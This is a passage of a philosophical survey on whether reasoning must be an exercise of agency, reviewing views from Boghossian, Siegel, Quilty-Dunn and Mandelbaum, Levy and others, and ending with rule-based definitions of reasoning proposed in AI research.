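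The sceptic might say instead that you don't control how your reasoning unfolds. Jenkins replies that something can be your action without your controlling it, because your actions are your exercises of control. If you had to control each action by performing another one, you would have to perform infinitely many. If you could control an action without doing anything, it would be mysterious what that control was. This reply is a bit too quick, because when people say that a driver controls a turn, they usually mean that the driver can adjust it or stop partway through, which doesn't require a separate action behind every action.

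Perhaps bodily actions differ from inferences in that you could have done otherwise. When you turn right on the way to the shops, you could have turned left, but you couldn't have avoided concluding that the streets are wet. Jenkins gives two replies. First, bodily actions have momentum, so a sprinter in mid-stride can't avoid still being in motion a moment later. Second, he thinks inferring is more like arriving at the other side of the street than like turning right, because inferring and arriving are both over as soon as they begin. Given everything that has happened up to the moment you arrive, you can't avoid arriving, but you still crossed the street.

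Reasoning still differs from walking, because you usually choose where you walk to but not what conclusion you reach. Jenkins's comparison with searching deals with this better. If you look for your keys and find them in the drawer, you didn't choose to find them there, but looking for them was plainly something you did. If you notice your friend Pierre come in while you are staring idly at a doorway, that isn't an action, but if you were looking for him, finding him is something you achieved. Jenkins thinks an inference can likewise be part of an action because of the larger activity it belongs to. He says the sceptic mistakenly expects each part of an action to count as an action on its own.

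According to *The activity of reasoning*, the larger activity is an action because it has an aim and the aim is yours. If you are trying to figure out whether the streets are wet and you succeed, you have achieved something you were aiming at. Digestion may have a function, but it isn't the pursuit of any aim of yours. You don't need to have set the aim consciously, just as you don't when you get up and walk around the room to stretch your legs.

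The sceptic could reply that reasoning gets its aim from whatever started it. If you ask yourself whether the streets are wet, the thoughts that follow are aimed at that question because you asked it. Jenkins answers that asking a question can't settle what your later thoughts are aimed at, because you may go off on a tangent. If you start by wondering whether the streets are wet and end up planning a holiday, you are no longer trying to answer the question you started with.

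This shows that the starting point isn't enough, but not that the missing part must be the thinker's own activity. Something in you that you don't control might keep your thoughts on the question. The sceptic could then explain why your reasoning has its aim without saying that you are active throughout. Jenkins's best support is therefore the comparison with searching and watching, which people readily count as activities even though searchers and watchers don't choose what they find or see.

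Jenkins's defence also covers less than Boghossian needs, because it supports the claim that working something out is an action but not the claim that every inference is one. Jenkins accepts that an inference outside any larger activity may not be an action, just as noticing Pierre may not be. If you wake up, remember the rain and at once conclude that the streets are wet, you may not have been trying to figure anything out. Boghossian says you had a tacit aim, but if you didn't, Jenkins's account gives no reason to call your inference an action.

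### Voluntary but not intentional

Hunter argues that even a single inference is an act, in which you cause yourself to believe something. On his view, inferring is itself a change in what you believe, much as crossing your legs is itself a change of position. It isn't a separate act that then produces a belief, as when you make yourself believe a glass is empty by emptying it. He agrees with the sceptic that nobody can infer intentionally, meaning in order to achieve some further end. But he thinks inferring can still be an act, because things without intentions can act, as acid acts on rubber when it dissolves it.

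That comparison weakens the connection between inference and agency. If inferring is an act only in the sense that dissolving rubber is, then something with no goals or representations could perform acts too, and calling inference an act doesn't show whether a reasoner must be an agent. Hunter's further claim that inference can be voluntary is more important. He counts something as voluntary if you did it, could reasonably have refrained, and weren't acting from ignorance.

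Hunter's examples are cases where the evidence is good but not conclusive. In one, Jones is on a ski trip and sees heavy rain, which tends to melt snow quickly. She could reasonably conclude that the snow on the slopes will melt soon, but she could also reasonably wait and see. Hunter says it is up to her which she does. He thinks Owens overlooks such cases, which are common, because Owens concentrates on conclusive evidence.

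An inference can be voluntary even if the thinker makes it unwillingly. Jones has spent a lot of money on her trip and doesn't want the snow to melt. In another of Hunter's examples, the police show Sarah evidence that her son is selling drugs. She wishes she were the kind of mother who could go on believing in his innocence, but she reluctantly concludes that he is guilty. Both women infer something they would rather not, which suggests that voluntary inference needn't be wishful thinking.

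The sceptic can still ask what settles the matter when the evidence leaves two reasonable options. If Jones simply finds that the rain convinces her, Owens's description fits. If she chooses to be convinced, she seems to be believing at will. Hunter denies that she makes such a choice, and says that drawing the inference just is taking the evidence to be adequate. It is hard to tell whether this is a third possibility or another way of saying that the rain convinces her.

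To preserve the idea that inference is voluntary, Hunter also has to deny that a step from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q" is an inference in its own right, since deduction leaves only one reasonable option. For example, Margaret believes that if it is raining, the snow will melt. She hears on the radio that it is raining and believes the report, though she knows that the announcer is sometimes talking about a distant city. Hunter says that her only inference is from the report to the rain, and that in coming to believe it was raining, she already came to believe that the snow would melt. This is a serious drawback of Hunter's view, because the step it excludes is almost everyone's standard example of inference.

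### Control that works through reasons

Pamela Hieronymi, whose idea of evaluative control Valaris uses, offers a different way to answer the sceptic. On her view, to believe that the streets are wet is to have settled for yourself whether they are wet. You control the belief by considering reasons that bear on that question, and your belief changes as your answer changes. By contrast, you control furniture by deciding where you want it and then putting it there.

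This also explains why you can't believe at will. The offer of a thousand pounds gives you a reason to want to believe that the streets are dry, but has no bearing on whether they are dry, so it can't help you settle that question. Hieronymi thinks your inability to believe for money results from the kind of control you have over your beliefs, and doesn't show that you have none. Leite, in *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, similarly says that you can be accountable for a belief that isn't under your voluntary control, as long as you can settle it by weighing reasons in deliberation.

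Boghossian's description of control doesn't quite fit this. He says that you must have been able to infer differently if you had thought it desirable. But Jones would have found it very desirable to conclude that the snow would last, and that alone wouldn't have enabled her to conclude it. He could say instead that you must have been able to infer differently if you had judged the evidence differently. This is much more plausible, but then it is less clear that whatever you control in this way must be a mental action, which is the step he needs.

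Kearl gives a more detailed account of how reasons could control an inference. Tia draws 99 balls from an urn that holds 100, sees that they are all black, and becomes confident that the last one is black too. Ham also draws 99 black balls, but then someone hits him on the head with a hammer, and the blow happens to make him confident that the last ball is black. Only Tia has made an inference. Kearl says this is because her conditional belief, that the last ball is black if the first 99 were, guided her to her conclusion.

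In Kearl's view, a conditional belief is a plan for thinking, just as an intention is a plan for acting. If Tia had held a different conditional belief, she would have reached a different conclusion, and her conditional beliefs respond to evidence. She didn't have to intend to reach a particular conclusion, or even to reason consciously. Kearl thinks sceptics go wrong by looking for control by intentions, which is only one kind of control. He also points out that people don't usually choose their intentions at will, so sceptics can't demand that whatever gives people control also be under their control.

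Such accounts may attribute agency too easily. Kieran Setiya, whose objection Jenkins discusses, agrees that people believe things for reasons. He says that if this is all "agency" means, we can accept that believing is an exercise of agency, but only in a deflationary sense that doesn't justify giving agency such an important place in our mental lives. Simion, in *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, likewise observes that agency over belief is easy to have if it requires only a capacity to respond to reasons. Engel (2019), in *Sobre a natureza da inferência em Boghossian*, argues against Boghossian that reasons and causes are related differently when you believe for a reason than when you act for one. Engel thinks inference only seems active because of its connection with belief.

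The sceptic and Hieronymi may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both can say that Jones's conclusion depends on how she assesses the evidence, and that she can't change it just by wanting to. They disagree about whether this is enough to call her active. If the aim is to explain why we can criticise her for reasoning badly, Hieronymi's answer seems better, because we do criticise people for how they assess evidence.

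### Responsibility without doing the work

Mark Richard accepts that people are responsible for their reasoning but denies that this requires them to perform it. His chapter *Is Reasoning a Form of Agency?*, from which Boghossian quotes long passages, compares a reasoner to a company's vice-president for quality control, who is responsible for what the assembly-line workers do but doesn't put the widgets together.

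Richard gives the example of a light that won't go on. You find yourself thinking that you probably pulled a wire out when you changed the bulb. A quick, automatic process that you didn't observe gave you this belief, but you can then check whether it follows, and keep it, give up your premise or suspend judgment. You are responsible for the belief because it is up to you whether to keep it. Richard thinks that much adult inference works this way, and is tempted to say that all of it does.

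Boghossian replies that this explains at most why you are responsible for the output of your reasoning, not how you can be responsible for the reasoning itself. You would be equally responsible for a belief that came to you by mere association, since once you noticed it, you ought to ask whether you had a good reason to keep it. He adds that to check the belief, you have to ask whether it really follows from what you know, which requires the kind of explicit reasoning Richard was trying to do without.

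Richard anticipates the first of these objections. He notes that a student who argues invalidly for a true conclusion loses credit for the argument. To explain this, he compares reasoning to implicit bias. We hold adults responsible for the mechanisms that produce biased beliefs, in that we expect them to change those mechanisms if they can and to watch for their effects if they can't. Boghossian answers that this is true only of people who know they have such mechanisms. He imagines someone who is colour-blind without knowing it. The person's judgments about colour are faulty, but we wouldn't call the person irrational for making them.

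Boghossian is right about the colour-blind person, and right that responsibility for a belief isn't the same as responsibility for the process behind it. But most adults know that they sometimes jump to conclusions, so Richard can hold them responsible for the tendency without saying that they perform each jump. Boghossian's point about checking shows that a responsible thinker must sometimes reason explicitly, so Richard shouldn't say that all reasoning is automatic. But it doesn't show that the original inference was an action, or rule out that most reasoning is automatic.

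Boghossian and Broome also appeal to the idea that reasoning is something we do, not something that just happens to us. Levy, in *Who is a Reasoner?*, objects that we also do things like waiting and resting. He suggests that calling something a thing a person does mostly shows that it is personal rather than subpersonal. This is a good objection, particularly since Strawson thinks that we mostly wait when we reason. Levy adds that responsibility may not require activity. Some philosophers, including Hieronymi, base responsibility on a person's evaluative judgments, which the person need not have chosen or even be aware of.

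### What follows for a definition

If the sceptic is right, a definition of reasoning shouldn't require it to be an action, because that would imply that nobody has ever reasoned. The definition would have to describe the process, including what sorts of states it involves and how the conclusion depends on the premises. Such a definition could be separate from intentional agency, but it wouldn't follow that something could reason without being an agent. Digestion isn't an action, but only living things digest. Similarly, perhaps only agents can have the beliefs that reasoning works on. Reasoning might still involve responsible agency, if people can be responsible for their conclusions in the way that Hieronymi or Richard describes.

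If the sceptic is wrong, reasoning can be an action, but it may not always be one. You can take a breath on purpose, but Jenkins notes that breathing is typically not an action, and we can define it without mentioning agents. Reasoning is different only if the same steps would not be reasoning if the thinker weren't pursuing an aim. Jenkins comes close to saying this, because he thinks a judgment or an inference is part of reasoning only if you make it in pursuit of an aim of your own. A definition with that condition would include at least minimal agency, and probably intentional agency. But Jenkins is defining conscious reasoning by a whole person, and he accepts that others use the word for unconscious and subpersonal processes, which his argument doesn't cover.

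## Philosophical definitions of reasoning that require no agency

If a definition of reasoning leaves out action, it needs some other way to distinguish reasoning from mere association. Boghossian doubts that there is one, which is his main reason for thinking that a reasoner must have an aim and take the premises to support the conclusion. Several philosophers have proposed alternatives, some of which describe only a process, while others also require a whole thinker who goes through it.

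### Transitions that depend on content

In a passage that Boghossian quotes, Hilary Kornblith compares a frog with a piping plover. The frog will suck up a piece of birdshot rolled in front of it as if it were a fly, and it will do the same with a second piece and a third. The plover learns from experience to stop its broken-wing display for an animal that has proved harmless. Kornblith thinks the only explanation is that the bird combines what it perceives now with stored information about the past. He calls this reasoning because the bird's representational states interact "on the basis of their content", meaning what they represent.

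Kornblith's definition doesn't mention goals or actions, and Boghossian objects that it is too broad. He imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", also thinks "But there is so much suffering in the world". The content of the first thought causes the second, but Boghossian says the depressive isn't inferring anything, because he hasn't made his own fun his reason for believing that the world is full of suffering.

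This example is less clear than it seems. Smithies thinks the depressive probably already believes that the world is full of suffering, and having fun just reminds him of it. That isn't an inference, because being reminded of a belief doesn't give you a new reason for it. Boghossian could stipulate that the depressive forms a new belief each time. But he wants his account to cover irrational inferences too, so he would have to explain why this is association and not a very irrational inference. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, suggests that the depressive may even be making an ordinary inference, for instance from the thought that his having fun is an anomaly.

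Siegel also describes association in a way that could help Kornblith. If you associate salt with pepper, any thought about salt can make you think of pepper, whether the thought is that the soup needs salt or that salt stops cars skidding. You are responding to the concept of salt, not the whole thought. So you could test the depressive by changing his first thought. If "I never have any fun" also makes him think of suffering, he is responding to the concept of fun, and Kornblith could exclude him by saying that reasoning depends on the content of whole thoughts. But if only the thought that he is having fun makes him think of suffering, Kornblith's definition includes him. Anyone who is sure he still isn't inferring should conclude that the definition is too broad.

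Under Kornblith's definition, reasoning is separate from intentional and responsible agency in both definition and extension, because representations can interact in a system that does nothing for reasons and that nobody could blame. Reasoning is also separate from minimal agency in definition, since Kornblith's definition requires representations but not goals. The plover doesn't show that reasoning and minimal agency are separate in extension, because it has the goal of protecting its nest. A better example would be a visual system that turned some representations into others and pursued no goals. Someone could reply that a system has representations only if it uses them to pursue goals. If so, anything that meets Kornblith's definition has minimal agency, even though the definition doesn't mention it.

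### Rules built into the mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, want a definition of inference that is useful in psychology, whether or not the inferences it covers justify anyone's beliefs. They think many inferences are quick, automatic and unconscious. Suppose you are so absorbed in a book that you don't notice your front door open and close, but a moment later you believe your roommate is home. Association could explain this belief. But if your landlord comes in more often than your roommate, and you know the landlord is abroad, your belief seems to depend on what you know about the landlord, even though you didn't consciously think about it.

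People who go through a harsh initiation to join a group often end up liking it more than people who joined a similar group without one. If association explained this, the unpleasant initiation should make them like the group less. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain it as an unconscious inference. A new member believes that he isn't stupid, and that he would be stupid to suffer for a group that was less than excellent, so he concludes that the group is excellent.

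Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish inference from association in two ways:

- **Logic.** An inference follows a rule of logic. A strange experiment might train you to think that the sun will one day explode whenever you think that Donald Trump is president, but no rule of logic leads from one thought to the other.
- **Evidence.** Evidence can change what you infer. If you learned that bananas were really red and that you had been the victim of an elaborate prank, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. Learning that Trump has no effect on the sun wouldn't break the association between those two thoughts. To break it, you would have to encounter each of them without the other.

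They call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition. A transition from one state to another is of this kind if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states are discursive, which means that they have a structure like that of a sentence. You can cut up a picture of a banana however you like and each piece will still show part of the scene, but if you cut a sentence in the middle of its words, the pieces are meaningless.
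2. A rule built into the system's architecture connects the two states. The structure of the first state fits the "if" part of the rule, and the structure of the second fits the "then" part.
3. No other factor intervenes to cause the transition.

For example, a mind might have a built-in rule that takes it from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and does the same for other adjectives and nouns. The mind makes such transitions unless something like a memory limit or a brain injury interferes. The mind doesn't have to represent the rule, so the definition avoids the regress that threatens the Taking Condition.

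This definition excludes the depressive, because no rule of logic leads from "I am having so much fun" to "There is so much suffering in the world". It would include him if he also believed that whenever he has fun, the world is full of suffering, and he combined the two beliefs. But then it would be natural to say that he was inferring. So Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can handle Boghossian's example without mentioning an aim, which weakens his claim that nothing else could separate inference from association. Boghossian can still say that a rule in your mental architecture doesn't explain why you are responsible for your conclusions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't try to explain this, because they want only to describe how minds work.

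In place of taking, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a disposition to endorse the transition, which involves no aim and needn't be conscious. Most people are disposed to endorse the step from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q", in the sense that they are disposed to think "p, therefore q". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a transition that the thinker is disposed to endorse a rich inferential transition. A logician who had come to believe that the step is invalid would not endorse it, even though her mind would still make it automatically.

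The main drawback of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition is that it is so strict. They say that going from the thought that apples are red to the thought that apples are coloured is an inference only if you also have the thought that red things are coloured, and that otherwise it is an association. Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, describes what looks like a third possibility, in which someone goes straight from "x is a whale" to "x is a mammal" without any further premise. This doesn't look like a simple link between the concepts of whale and mammal, since the thought that x is not a whale wouldn't have the same effect. It is hard to believe that such a step is never an inference.

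Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that you can decide what to think about, but that inferential transitions themselves aren't intentional acts. They find it hard to imagine someone who attended to "p" and "if p, then q" without distraction and decided not to conclude that q. They leave open whether a bare inferential transition might still be something an agent does. For example, if somebody mentions polar bears, you will think about polar bears, and perhaps this is something you do even though you can't help it.

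Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account doesn't mention goals, acting for reasons or control, so it is separate in definition from all three senses of agency. It is probably separate in extension too. A theorem prover has built-in rules that apply to formulas because of their structure, so it fits the account almost perfectly, provided that its formulas represent something. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think early visual processing doesn't fit, because it follows rules but not logical ones. Boghossian also excludes the visual system, but because people don't control it. Excluding the visual system therefore doesn't require making agency part of the definition of reasoning.

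### Inferring without knowing why

Siegel is interested in inferences that make a thinker more or less rational, so she sets aside processes in early vision that cannot justify beliefs. Unlike Boghossian, she denies that thinkers must be able to tell why they reached their conclusions.

In one of her examples, you usually eat three slices of pepperoni pizza, but tonight you don't want any more after the first, and you conclude that the pizza is yucky. Without knowing it, you are responding to several things. The pepperoni tastes very salty and looks greasy. It reminds you of someone you dislike, who loves pepperoni. You have also suddenly felt the force of moral arguments against eating meat. If the greasy look turned out to be glare from the lights, or if the moral arguments stopped moving you, you would be less inclined to believe that the pizza is yucky.

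Siegel thinks this is an inference because your belief is only as good as the reasons behind it. The fact that someone you dislike loves pepperoni is a bad reason to think that the pizza is yucky, and the salt and grease may be better reasons. In another example, you listen to a post office clerk talking to a customer and conclude that the clerk is kind. You are responding to her tone of voice, facial expressions and how she handles the packages, but you couldn't say what made you think she was kind.

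A defender of the Taking Condition could say that you take these things to support your conclusion without realising it. Siegel considers two versions of this reply. In the first, you take it only that something or other about the clerk shows that she is kind. This doesn't explain why you reached your conclusion, because her particular tone and expressions led you to it. In the second, you take her tone and expressions to support your conclusion but can never become aware of doing so. This fits the example, but it is hard to see what it adds to the simpler claim that you responded to her tone and expressions. This is a good argument for leaving taking out of the definition.

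Siegel proposes that inferring is a distinctive way of responding to information, which produces a conclusion. She doesn't define this kind of response further, but she contrasts it with other ways in which one thought can follow another:

- You look for your passport in three rooms and then come to believe that it isn't anywhere else in the house. If the belief just came to you, it may not be a response to your search at all.
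- You think that sixteen people fit in the room, and then that there are sixteen days until the next full moon, because the sentences have a similar rhythm.
- You believe that there are pelicans nearby, so you look out for them and see one. You believe you are seeing a pelican because you see it, and you didn't infer this from your earlier belief.

Siegel compares inference with finding a joke funny. A joke can deserve your amusement even if you can't say what is funny about it. People don't usually decide to be amused, so the comparison suggests that an inference can be a sensible response without being an action.

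Siegel's proposal doesn't mention intentions or aims, so it is separate in definition from intentional agency. It is also separate from responsible agency, unless Boghossian is right that we can assess people's reasoning as rational or irrational only if they control it. Whether the proposal is separate from agency in extension is harder to say. Siegel credits inferences to a whole thinker, who must have beliefs or similar states that can be better or worse justified. If a thinker could have beliefs but no goals, that thinker could infer without being an agent.

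### Toddlers, dogs and basing

Another reason to drop the Taking Condition is that it seems to exclude thinkers who can't reflect on their reasoning. Smithies describes a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!". She seems to know who is there, and it is hard to see how she could know except by inference. But she presumably lacks the concept of one thing supporting another. A dog that hears the door and grabs a ball to play with seems to know who is there in the same way.

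Boghossian could reply that we don't hold toddlers or dogs responsible for their inferences. Smithies points out that we don't hold them responsible for their actions either, yet they still act for reasons. This is a good reply to the view that a creature must be responsible for its inferences to infer at all. It is less effective against Boghossian, who stipulates that he is discussing only inferences for which people are responsible.

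Smithies thinks that inference is one kind of basing, and that basing often isn't an action. For example, you can believe that the sky is blue because it looks blue, or feel sad because you have lost something you value. Boghossian thinks that people base each action on an aim and a view about how to achieve it. On this view, if basing were always an action, each act of basing would require another, and so on without end. Some basing must therefore happen without agency, and Smithies sees no good reason to think that inference is different.

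Smithies allows that people sometimes reason actively, as when they concentrate on a puzzle, but he thinks reasoning can also happen passively. You might go to bed wondering how a friend will react to a forecast of rain, and wake up knowing that your friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride. He compares reasoning to imagination, since you can try to picture a scene, but images can also come to you in a dream.

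He also argues that taking doesn't distinguish inference from association. Suppose the depressive mistakenly takes the fact that he is having fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and this makes him believe, by mere association, that he is the King of Spain. He clearly hasn't inferred this. But the same thoughts could also have led him, by mere association, to believe that the world is full of suffering. He still wouldn't have inferred it, even though he took his premise to support it. Boghossian can say that taking has to lead to the conclusion in the right way, but he doesn't say what the right way is.

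Smithies doesn't define inference, and he doubts that anyone can define it in more basic terms, so he offers no definition to check for reliance on agency. He does give reasons to think that something can infer without being a responsible agent, and that an inference needn't be an action. But his examples, toddlers and dogs, have goals and act on them, so they don't show that anything could infer without minimal agency.

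### Whether an aim brings agency back

In *Against the Taking Condition* (2016), McHugh and Way also reject the condition, but they accept Boghossian's view that inferring is an exercise of agency because people do it with an aim. They develop this idea in *What is reasoning?* (2018).

McHugh and Way begin by arguing that following a rule for changing your beliefs isn't enough for reasoning. Someone who is afraid of spiders might follow the rule of dropping any belief that there is a spider around, but a person who does this to stay calm isn't reasoning. They think reasoning also requires the aim of getting things right, or in their terms, of having "fitting" attitudes. A belief is fitting if it is true, and an intention is fitting if what you intend is worth choosing. You can play chess without trying to win, but they think you can't reason without this aim, just as you can't build a house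 without aiming to provide shelter.

The aim lets McHugh and Way exclude the depressive, who isn't trying to get anything right when he thinks about suffering. They also use it to explain why it is odd to draw a conclusion while judging that your premises don't support it. If you do this, you are pursuing the truth by a method you admit is unreliable. Hlobil (2018) argues in *Goodness-Fixing Isn’t Good Enough* that this explanation is unsatisfying. If he is right, McHugh and Way have one less reason to think that an aim can explain what taking is supposed to explain.

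An aim needn't involve agency if it is only a function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood, but they aren't agents. If reasoning had an aim only in this sense, a part of the mind or a machine could reason. McHugh and Way use "aim" in a stronger sense. They limit their topic to conscious, active reasoning by a whole person, and they say that reasoning is active because it has an aim. So their account doesn't separate reasoning from agency, either in definition or in extension.

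Their explanation of how the aim guides a reasoner involves much less agency than this suggests. They say you have the aim if you have certain dispositions. For example, you tend to believe what people tell you, but you don't believe Joe if you think he is a liar. You stop using a pattern of reasoning if you notice that it is a fallacy. If your beliefs imply something that seems very improbable, you may give up one of them instead of accepting it. You don't need to think about truth while you do any of this. They can't say you infer because you believe inferring will get you to the truth, since getting from that belief to the inference would take practical reasoning, which would need an aim of its own, and so on.

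A program could have similar dispositions. For example, a theorem prover could drop one of its premises whenever it derived a contradiction. If dispositions are enough for an aim, such a program might have one. The aim would then bring back something like the goals in minimal agency, but not intentions or control. If not, McHugh and Way still need to explain, without appealing to reasoning, what else makes an aim yours. The aim therefore doesn't clearly exclude the program, although their decision to discuss only conscious reasoning by persons does.

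### A feeling that the conclusion follows

Shea looks for an account of reasoning between Kornblith's transitions and Boghossian's taking. He thinks Kornblith leaves out the sense people often have that a conclusion follows from what they already think. Boghossian says people tacitly believe that it follows, but a tacit belief wouldn't make an inference feel any different, and young children and animals may not have the concepts such a belief requires.

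Shea suggests that the missing element is a feeling of reliability that accompanies the step from premises to conclusion. Suppose you know that if a card's top is green, its bottom is red. You see that the top is green and conclude that the bottom is red. Now suppose you know that if a card's top is blue, its bottom is yellow. You see that the bottom isn't yellow and conclude that the top isn't blue. Both inferences are valid, but the first feels smoother to most people. Shea thinks that experience shapes such feelings, so that a pattern of inference comes to feel less reliable if it leads to contradictions, disappointed expectations or disagreement with other people.

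Psychologists have found that people have similar feelings about what they perceive and remember, and that these feelings affect whether they look for more information. There is also evidence that people feel more or less sure of their conclusions. But this research doesn't directly show that people have a separate feeling about the step itself, so Shea's proposal remains a plausible hypothesis.

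He thinks the example of the depressive covers two different cases. Sometimes the thought about suffering just intrudes, and the depressive has not inferred anything. At other times the depressive does infer that there is so much suffering in the world, but feels that this doesn't really follow. Shea's distinction explains why people might disagree about the example.

Shea says that the feeling doesn't turn a transition into an action. He thinks that conscious inferences are mental actions, but that unconscious inferences, if there are any, probably are not. He doesn't decide whether the feeling is part of what makes something an inference, so he hasn't fully defined reasoning. Someone else could define reasoning as a transition that depends on content and comes with a feeling of high or low reliability. This would define reasoning separately from all three senses of agency. It would exclude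 theorem provers if they have no feelings, whether or not they are agents.

### Defining the reasoner first

Levy thinks, in *Who is a Reasoner?*, we should work out who counts as a reasoner before asking what reasoning is. According to Levy, you are a reasoner if other people can represent you as if you were reasoning fully consciously and explicitly, even if you aren't. Levy wants to include infants, the person in Siegel's pepperoni example and possibly crows, since we make sense of what they do by describing them as reasoning.

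Levy compares this to the way economists describe choices. If your preferences are consistent in certain ways, economists can describe you as if you were maximising a quantity called utility, even if you never calculate anything. But a description can be useful without being true. Levy imagines a village where the tractors have a stronger reverse gear than forward gear. The children say the tractors go up steep hills backwards because the tractors are afraid to see what lies ahead. This might help the children predict how the tractors will move, but it doesn't explain how tractors work.

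Levy therefore adds that a real mental process must lead from the premises to the conclusion, and that the thinker must form the conclusion in response to the premises. Levy suggests this means responding with the aim of settling a question. If you are planning a journey from King's Cross to Bethnal Green and don't care that your route ends at Liverpool Street, you aren't really reasoning about how to get to Bethnal Green. You needn't think about this aim, but it must affect how your thoughts develop.

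Levy thinks settling a question is a better aim for reasoning than the one McHugh and Way propose. If you think "Today is Wednesday, so 71 is prime", you get a true belief, but it is hard to see what question you could be trying to settle. But Levy's aim may exclude too much. Suppose it occurs to you that a school meeting on Wednesday will fall on your birthday. Levy thinks this is more like a flash of insight than reasoning, though some cases like it might count. If it isn't reasoning, the quick step from last night's rain to wet streets may not be either, though it is a standard example of inference.

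Levy doubts that reasoning is active, and Levy's definition doesn't require a reasoner to perform a mental action. But the definition still involves agency, because it defines a reasoning agent, and people represent someone as reasoning to make sense of an agent's behaviour. You could replace "agent" with "system", but the system would still need to aim at settling questions, which is a kind of goal. So Levy's account isn't separate from minimal agency in definition, and it probably isn't separate in extension either. Levy can accept that anything that reasons must be an agent, while denying that reasoning is an exercise of agency.

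### Choosing a concept or finding a kind

Boghossian and Levy also disagree about what makes a definition of reasoning good. Boghossian stipulates basing, quality and responsibility because they suit his purpose in epistemology. Levy replies that reasoning is a natural kind of psychological process. The members of a natural kind belong together because of what they are like, regardless of our interests. Chemists found out what gold is, for example, and couldn't have settled the question by citing their interest in shiny yellow metals.

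Levy's main evidence that reasoning is a natural kind is that psychologists and cognitive scientists use the concept so often. This evidence is fairly weak, because scientists can use one word for several different processes. Levy also argues that philosophers wouldn't care so much about reasoning if it were an artificial grouping. But Boghossian wants to explain responsibility for belief, which gives him a good reason to care about his grouping even if it is artificial.

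Levy adds that the argument doesn't strictly need reasoning to be a natural kind. It is enough if a definition limited to conscious, explicit reasoning explains less than a broader one. This weaker claim is more plausible, but it brings Levy closer to Boghossian, because how much a concept explains depends on what you want to explain. A broad concept may better explain how infants and adults reach their conclusions, while a narrow one may better explain why we criticise only the adults.

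Conscious reasoning could also be a natural kind of its own within a larger natural kind that includes unconscious reasoning. Levy thinks a single account of both is better because it is simpler, but simplicity is an advantage only if the two work in much the same way. There is some evidence that they do. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if p, then q" and then saw "p" too briefly to notice it. This primed them to think of "q". Seeing "q" too briefly to notice it didn't prime them to think of "p", which doesn't follow from "q" and the sentence they had read.

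Whether you find that reasoning requires agency depends partly on your method. If you stipulate that reasoners are responsible for their inferences, you make responsible agency part of the concept before looking at any examples, whereas if you look for a natural kind, you have to find out whether all its members involve agency. Philosophers who look for a natural kind disagree about its boundaries. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum exclude early vision because it doesn't follow rules of logic, and they say Kornblith's broader definition misses this natural boundary. Levy requires a whole thinker who aims to settle a question, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't mention any aim.

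Experiments could help settle some of these disagreements. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum predict that when people go from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured", either they use an extra premise or conditioning can break the link. If psychologists found such a transition that used no extra premise and that conditioning couldn't break, that would be evidence against their definition. Experiments couldn't show in the same way that Boghossian was wrong to stipulate responsibility, but they might show that few human inferences involve the control he thinks responsibility requires.

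## Definitions of reasoning written for AI research

People who build and test AI systems need a definition of reasoning that they can check against a machine. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions come close, but they were written for human psychology. AI researchers have recently tried to write exact definitions. These help determine whether reasoning requires agency, because having to write down every condition makes it harder to assume an agent without noticing.

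Many definitions in the field are only a sentence or two long. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions by applying logical principles or drawing inferences, and says that automatic pattern matching typically wouldn't count. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes AI reasoning as applying transformations or inference rules to internal representations to produce new knowledge, actions or plans. Neither definition mentions an agent, but both are imprecise. In the first, "valid conclusions" seems to exclude fallacious reasoning. "Automatic" might mean fast or unconscious, but if it means that nobody controls the process, the definition brings back Boghossian's requirement of control.

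### Reasoning as applying rules

Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, give a much more exact definition. They describe a system at step t by its state, Sₜ = ⟨Bₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ⟩:

- Bₜ is the system's beliefs, which it either started with or reached at earlier steps.
- Eₜ is its evidence, meaning information from outside.
- Rₜ is the set of rules it currently has.

Reasoning is the repeated application of these rules to beliefs and evidence, where every new set of beliefs results from applying a rule. Local rules change beliefs, and meta rules change the rules themselves. Lawrence and Maasch, in *What is AI Reasoning?*, a shorter statement of the same view, write the two changes at each step as

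Bₜ = rᴸ(Bₜ₋₁, Eₜ)

Rₜ = rᴹ(Rₜ₋₁, Bₜ, Eₜ)

where rᴸ is a local rule and rᴹ is a meta rule. The rain inference fits this easily:

1. At the start, B₀ contains "it rained last night" and "if it rained, the streets are wet". E₀ is empty. R₀ contains the rule that takes "p" and "if p, then q" to "q", a rule for correcting mistakes, and a meta rule that leaves the rules as they are.
2. At step 1 there is no new evidence, so E₁ is empty too. The system applies the "if p, then q" rule to B₀, which adds "the streets are wet". B₁ therefore contains three beliefs. The meta rule changes nothing, so R₁ is the same as R₀.
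3. At step 2 you look out of the window and see dry streets, so E₂ contains "the streets are dry". The correction rule drops the belief that the evidence contradicts, drops the conditional that led to it, and adds the evidence. B₂ contains "it rained last night" and "the streets are dry".

Up to step 1, this describes you and the theorem prover equally well. A more interesting meta rule would matter if you had heard about the rain from a weather app. If the app kept getting things wrong, you might drop your rule of believing it.

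The rules can also come from outside logic. Bayes' rule, for instance, tells you how to change a probability when you get new evidence. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that it rained, and streets are wet 90% of the time after rain and 10% of the time otherwise. You see wet streets. The rule gives (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), so you should now be about 79% sure that it rained. You applied the rule exactly, even though the conclusion is uncertain.

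Lawrence and Maasch call a step valid if and only if it arises from applying one of the system's current rules to its state. Read strictly, this excludes evidence that has only just arrived, though they presumably mean to include it. A step is sound if it is valid and everything it relies on is true by some external standard. For example, a valid inference from the belief that it rained is not sound if you only dreamed the rain.

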